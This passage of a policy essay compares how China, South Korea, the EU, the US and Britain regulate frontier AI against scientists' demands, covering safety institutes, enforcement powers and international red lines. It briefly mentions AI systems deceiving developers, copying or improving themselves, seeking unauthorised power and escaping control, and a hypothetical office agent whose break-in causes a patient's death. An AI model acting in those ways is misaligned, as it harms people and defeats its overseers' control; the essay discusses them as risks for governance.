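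This approval system is much closer in form to licensing than anything in the West, because a service can't lawfully launch if an official refuses it. But its purpose is very different. Approval depends on whether a service could influence the public, not on whether the model has dangerous abilities. A chatbot for teenagers therefore needs approval, but the measures exempt research and internal use, including a model that designs pathogens in a private laboratory. Developers also don't need permission for a large training run, and even a perfect score on political questions would be almost no evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

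The system still matters for extreme risk because China already has much of what a frontier licence would need, including a regulator with the power to refuse approval, a testing routine and companies that are used to both. Under the 2024 standard, providers should also pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with biological weapons. Officials repeated the concern about loss of control in a national AI safety framework in 2025. Neither document requires developers to test for these abilities, but adding such tests to an existing approval process would be much easier than creating a new one.

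If a Chinese company built the office agent, it could train the model and use it internally without telling the regulator. It would need the assessment and registration before selling the agent to the public, but might need neither if it sold only to businesses. After the break-in, China's cybersecurity rules would require a report within hours, mainly from whoever runs the attacked network, in this case the hospital. The authorities could suspend the developer's service. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has also allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for violations with especially serious consequences.

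### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the act concerns industrial policy, labels for AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, but Article 32 resembles the scientists' demands. Under it, the developer of a system above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

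The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. When the act took effect, the ministry reportedly said that no existing model met all the conditions. If so, the safety duties applied to no one at first. A company can calculate the computing power before it starts training a model, but the additional conditions make it harder to know in advance whether the law will cover that model.

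The office agent would exceed the computing threshold three times over and could plausibly meet the other conditions. If it did, its developer would have to assess the risks during training, run its incident system and report to the ministry. A foreign company this large would also need a representative in South Korea. Article 32 sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting the patient's death. The ministry could investigate the company and order it to stop or correct a violation.

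If the company ignored the order, it could face a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about half a minute. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer is more likely to comply to protect its reputation and its relations with the government than to avoid the fine.

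### Did lawmakers listen to the scientists?

China's measures and the EU's duties for general-purpose models match some of the scientists' demands, but the papers did not prompt them. China's measures took effect two months before the scientists published their first paper, and the European Parliament had proposed the EU duties that June. The papers may still have affected later details.

The best evidence of influence is Bengio's role in Europe, where he chaired the working group that drafted the Code's measures on reducing systemic risk. The Code includes safety margins, outside evaluators and something close to a safety case, so his views very likely had some effect on it. But he was one of several chairs, more than a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, and the Code had to stay within an act that legislators had already passed.

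In California, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 names Bengio as leader of the *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts wrote for governments, and relies on it to describe AI's risks and the dilemma of acting before the evidence is complete. The analysis also mentions the 2023 statement on extinction. The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto favoured transparency about the safety cases developers use, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to make them. The findings at the start of SB 53 credit the working group and name no individual scientist.

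Bengio and Hinton also publicly supported New York's bill. In both states, the law that passed was weaker than the version they had backed. Their reputation probably helped put extreme risk on the agenda, but it didn't outweigh the companies' objections to particular clauses. In China, Lan Xue, who co-wrote one of the papers, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, which gives him direct access to officials. No Chinese or South Korean rule is known to cite either paper.

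### The laws against the demands

The table grades each demand by the strongest measure in the laws described above, with a short note where a law meets only part of the demand.

| Demand | European Union | California | New York and Illinois | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of AI research money for safety | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Registration | In force, for models above 10^25 operations | Nothing | Enacted, for companies only | In force, for public services | Nothing |
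| Incident reports | In force | In force, mostly after physical harm | Enacted, within 72 hours | In force, for cyber incidents | In force, without a fixed deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | In force | In force, for risk staff | Enacted in Illinois only | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
| Supercomputer monitoring | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside evaluation | In force for official access; pledge for independent testers | Nothing beyond disclosure | Enacted in Illinois, for compliance audits from 2028 | In force, mainly for content | Nothing |
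| Safety case | Pledge, in the Code | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Enacted, through product liability | Nothing in SB 53 | Nothing in either act | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
| Published if-then commitments | Pledge, mostly shared with the regulator | In force, with content left to the company | Enacted, with content left to the company | Nothing | Nothing |
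| Licence to develop | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; approval applies to public launch | Nothing |
| Power to halt | In force, for the European market | Nothing | Nothing | In force, for public services | In force, for violations of the act |
| Security against state-level hackers | Nothing at that level | Nothing beyond disclosure | Nothing beyond disclosure | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing |

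## Are there public bodies able to enforce the demands?

Bengio and colleagues wanted expert, well-funded national institutions that could act quickly and broker agreements with other countries, because a legal power to halt a model is of little use unless officials can tell when to use it. No public body has all of this. Britain's testing team is strong but can't make a company hand over a model. The European Union has the legal power but a much shorter record of testing. The United States, where most of the developers are, gives its testing centre $10 million a year, the same as in 2024.

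### Four institutes

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Biden administration founded an American counterpart, also called the AI Safety Institute, within the standards institute NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then, Trump had told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" because he thought the technology had a branding problem (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

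| | Britain's AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office | South Korea's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | About €46.5 million to set it up | Funded through the state research institute that hosts it |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Under a third of the British institute's total | More than 125 in 2025, including many lawyers and policy staff | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 |
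| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with the main developers | Voluntary agreements with the main developers | Can demand it by law since August 2026 | By cooperation |
| Power over developers | None | None | Fines, required safety measures, removal from the European market | None; the science ministry holds the powers |

The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. The ratios are compatible because Transformer's figure for the American budget includes half of a $10 million federal loan that the centre is spending over two years.

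In early 2026, Anthropic was spending the equivalent of the American centre's annual appropriation on research every four and a half hours, and the equivalent of the British institute's £66 million (about $88 million) roughly every 39 hours. This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because testing a model costs far less than building one. The British institute also has priority access to computing worth more than £1 billion, according to the AI Security Institute. But both institutes compete with the developers for the same few hundred specialists, and neither can match the developers' salaries. The EU has addressed the shortage partly by contracting out work, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of work on testing models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

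### Testing is not the same as compelling

A public body that can test AI models but has no enforcement powers can tell the developer about a danger and warn ministers. The developer then decides what to do about it, and whether to hand over its next model for testing. A body that can compel access can demand the model and punish a developer that refuses. A body that can block releases can keep a model off the market even if the developer disputes the finding.

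The British institute has achieved a lot without such powers. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, Britain's science and technology department. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several flaws discovered by the British institute but none discovered by the American centre. This is only weak evidence that the American testers are less skilled, since they may report their findings privately.

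A developer may also be more open with a tester that can't fine it. Air accident investigators in many countries have no power to punish anyone, partly so that pilots will talk to them. But the British institute has no legal right to examine a model, as those investigators do with wreckage. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. The request may help explain why Anthropic held back its latest model that month, which led to questions for the prime minister in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

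Even a seventeen-day interruption could cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for private British testing firms, many of which could use its free testing software, Inspect. They also suggest that it work on ways to trace what AI agents do. This would give the institute useful work whenever a foreign government cut off its access. It wouldn't solve the access problem, because private testing firms have no more right to see a model than the institute does.

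The American centre has a different weakness, which is that its own government can ignore it. The centre appears to have tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Under Trump's June order, the National Security Agency decides which models to review, and officials need only consult the centre's parent institute about the tests.

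A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticises the agency for both writing the tests and judging the results, because nobody outside would catch a mistake. It suggests using government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's and Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. The assessments would mainly concern hacking, and the suggested first-year budget is $30–75 million, at least three times the American centre's appropriation.

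Of the four institutes, only the EU AI Office can act against a developer, and it hasn't yet shown that it can do so quickly.

### Britain's missing law

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included a vaguer version. More than two years later, the government has not published a frontier AI bill, so the promise still counts as a pledge on the five-grade scale.

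A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, took office in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to have trouble balancing domestic priorities with a harsher international climate. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that by October his government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI safety while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

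On 12 October, ministers announced protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they include changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The measures would help Britain cope with an attack, but they are not known to include a duty on developers to open their models to the institute. Twelve days later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package that combined protection from threats with spreading AI around the country and helping British AI firms to grow.

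In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to go much further and support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

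*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, is closer to what the scientists asked for. Anthropic later refused to give this Commons committee an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, nine of which have a clear counterpart in the 2024 paper. For example, there is no legal right to examine models, and there are no independent checks of safety claims, controls on internal use, incident reports, liability, whistleblower protection or "power to stop". The committee can't legislate, but by convention the government has two months to reply, so an answer is due in January 2027.

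A law on access would have some effect even on American companies. If Britain made testing a condition of selling a model there, a developer that the White House had asked not to take part would have to choose between an informal request and a legal duty. It might delay its British launch, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU. The institute would then lose its early access to the model, and British customers would have to wait for the product.

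### The American centre and the White House

According to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

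In May, the Commerce Department seemed to expand the centre's official role by announcing new agreements for it to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department soon removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Some officials thought the June order had given the centre's work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

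OpenAI asked for the centre to be strengthened. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican like the president, argued in *CAISI Letter* that its research makes American developers more competitive. In August, Congress began asking why the publications had stopped.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

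The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings on subjects such as biological weapons to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

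The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership".

The official reason has some merit, because those deciding what to do about Fable and Mythos in June apparently paid little attention to the centre. But more direct access to the president could have come with a guarantee that the centre would keep publishing. Without publication, neither Congress nor outside scientists can tell whether an official has altered a result. The centre also lacks the usual protections of an independent regulator, such as a director with a fixed term, and the removal of Burns showed how easily a president can take advantage of this.

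Congress could give the centre some protection. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and let it license the organisations that audit developers. Even $100 million is less than Anthropic spends on research in two days. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer in the summer that a frightening incident might suddenly create support for a stronger centre. OpenAI's agents have since alarmed much of the world, but the centre's appropriation is still $10 million.

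### What international bodies can decide

No country can manage an international race on its own. Several international bodies now deal with advanced AI, but none can order a developer or a government to do anything.

| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Governments, with companies and researchers | Declarations | Only the text, which each government is free to reject |
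| Network of AI safety institutes, since 2024 | Ten founding members, including Britain, the US, the EU, Japan and South Korea, but not China | Joint tests and shared methods | Its own technical work |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, chaired by Bengio | A summary of the evidence | Its findings; it makes no policy recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly assessments, excluding military AI | Its findings, which must not prescribe policy |

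The summits have gained participants but lost much of their focus on extreme risk. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 dealt mainly with frontier AI and warned of potentially catastrophic harm. Twenty-eight countries and the EU backed it, including the United States and China (blogger tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). At Seoul in May 2024, besides the companies' pledges, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

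That meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025, and its declaration contained no such thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, but Britain and the United States refused. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

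The network of institutes does more practical work. Its members have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ, for instance when they question a model in several languages. Britain also promised to publish its best practice for evaluations at a meeting of the institutes in July 2026, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Common methods would be important to a treaty, because two governments can't enforce a shared limit if their tests give different results. But the network has no right to access any company's models, and China would have to accept methods it didn't help write.

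Bengio's report has probably had more intellectual influence than any of the declarations. California legislators used it when they considered SB 53. It can describe a growing danger to governments but can't recommend licensing, which makes it easier for countries with opposing policies to nominate experts. The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a similar restriction. The Assembly appointed the panel's members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

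There is one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and sets no limits on model capabilities.

### From national regulators to a world body

The scientists' own requests have become more international and more specific about what countries should forbid. In March 2024, two months before the *Science* article, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others met in Beijing for the second of the dialogues that began at Ditchley. They proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power in ways its developers did not authorise, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities.

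The Venice dialogue in September 2024 dealt with what governments would need to enforce such limits. Its signatories wanted each country to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI emergencies, and these authorities to agree on minimum precautions, such as registering models and reporting incidents. They also called for international funds for research on safety and on verification, meaning ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement. They wanted these funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, a much vaguer target than a third.

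In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for a technically capable body to coordinate national safety authorities. That body would still have a modest role, because the national authorities would keep the power to act.

That September, more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on binding international limits by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments are not known to have agreed on any. In October, Hinton and Bengio also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2024 paper had only called for governments to be ready to halt such systems.

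In the summer of 2026, according to FAS, leading scientists called for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Even that agency can't stop a country from building a bomb. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other countries each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way would have the least power over the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, unless both accepted inspections because they feared each other's systems more than they disliked being inspected.

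### Why governments have refused

The American objection is partly about winning the race with China and partly about who would be in charge. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) quotes Vice-President JD Vance as saying at the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". American diplomats opposed the scientific panel as an overreach by the UN, though the panel can't regulate anything.

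Britain's reasons for not signing the declaration in Paris were narrower. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A stricter text might therefore have been easier for Britain to sign, but harder for the United States.

China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. It signed the Paris declaration, favours a leading role for the UN, and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In the proposal, China emphasises sharing technology with poorer countries and respecting each state's sovereignty. It has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and without inspections its rivals would have trouble trusting any promise to slow AI development.

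Verification is the most serious obstacle. A government that suspects others of cheating has a reason to cheat first, and inspectors who monitored only computing power would miss progress from better methods. The signatories in Venice and Shanghai therefore asked for research on verification as well as rules.

For now, Britain is looking for partners among what its then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "middle powers", such as France, Germany and Canada. Kendall told Reuters that interest rose in April after the British institute showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The institute has since signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart (ADS, *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*). Such countries can pool their testers without waiting for the United States or China. They would have more influence over American developers if they also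 agreed to require testing before a model is sold in any of their markets.
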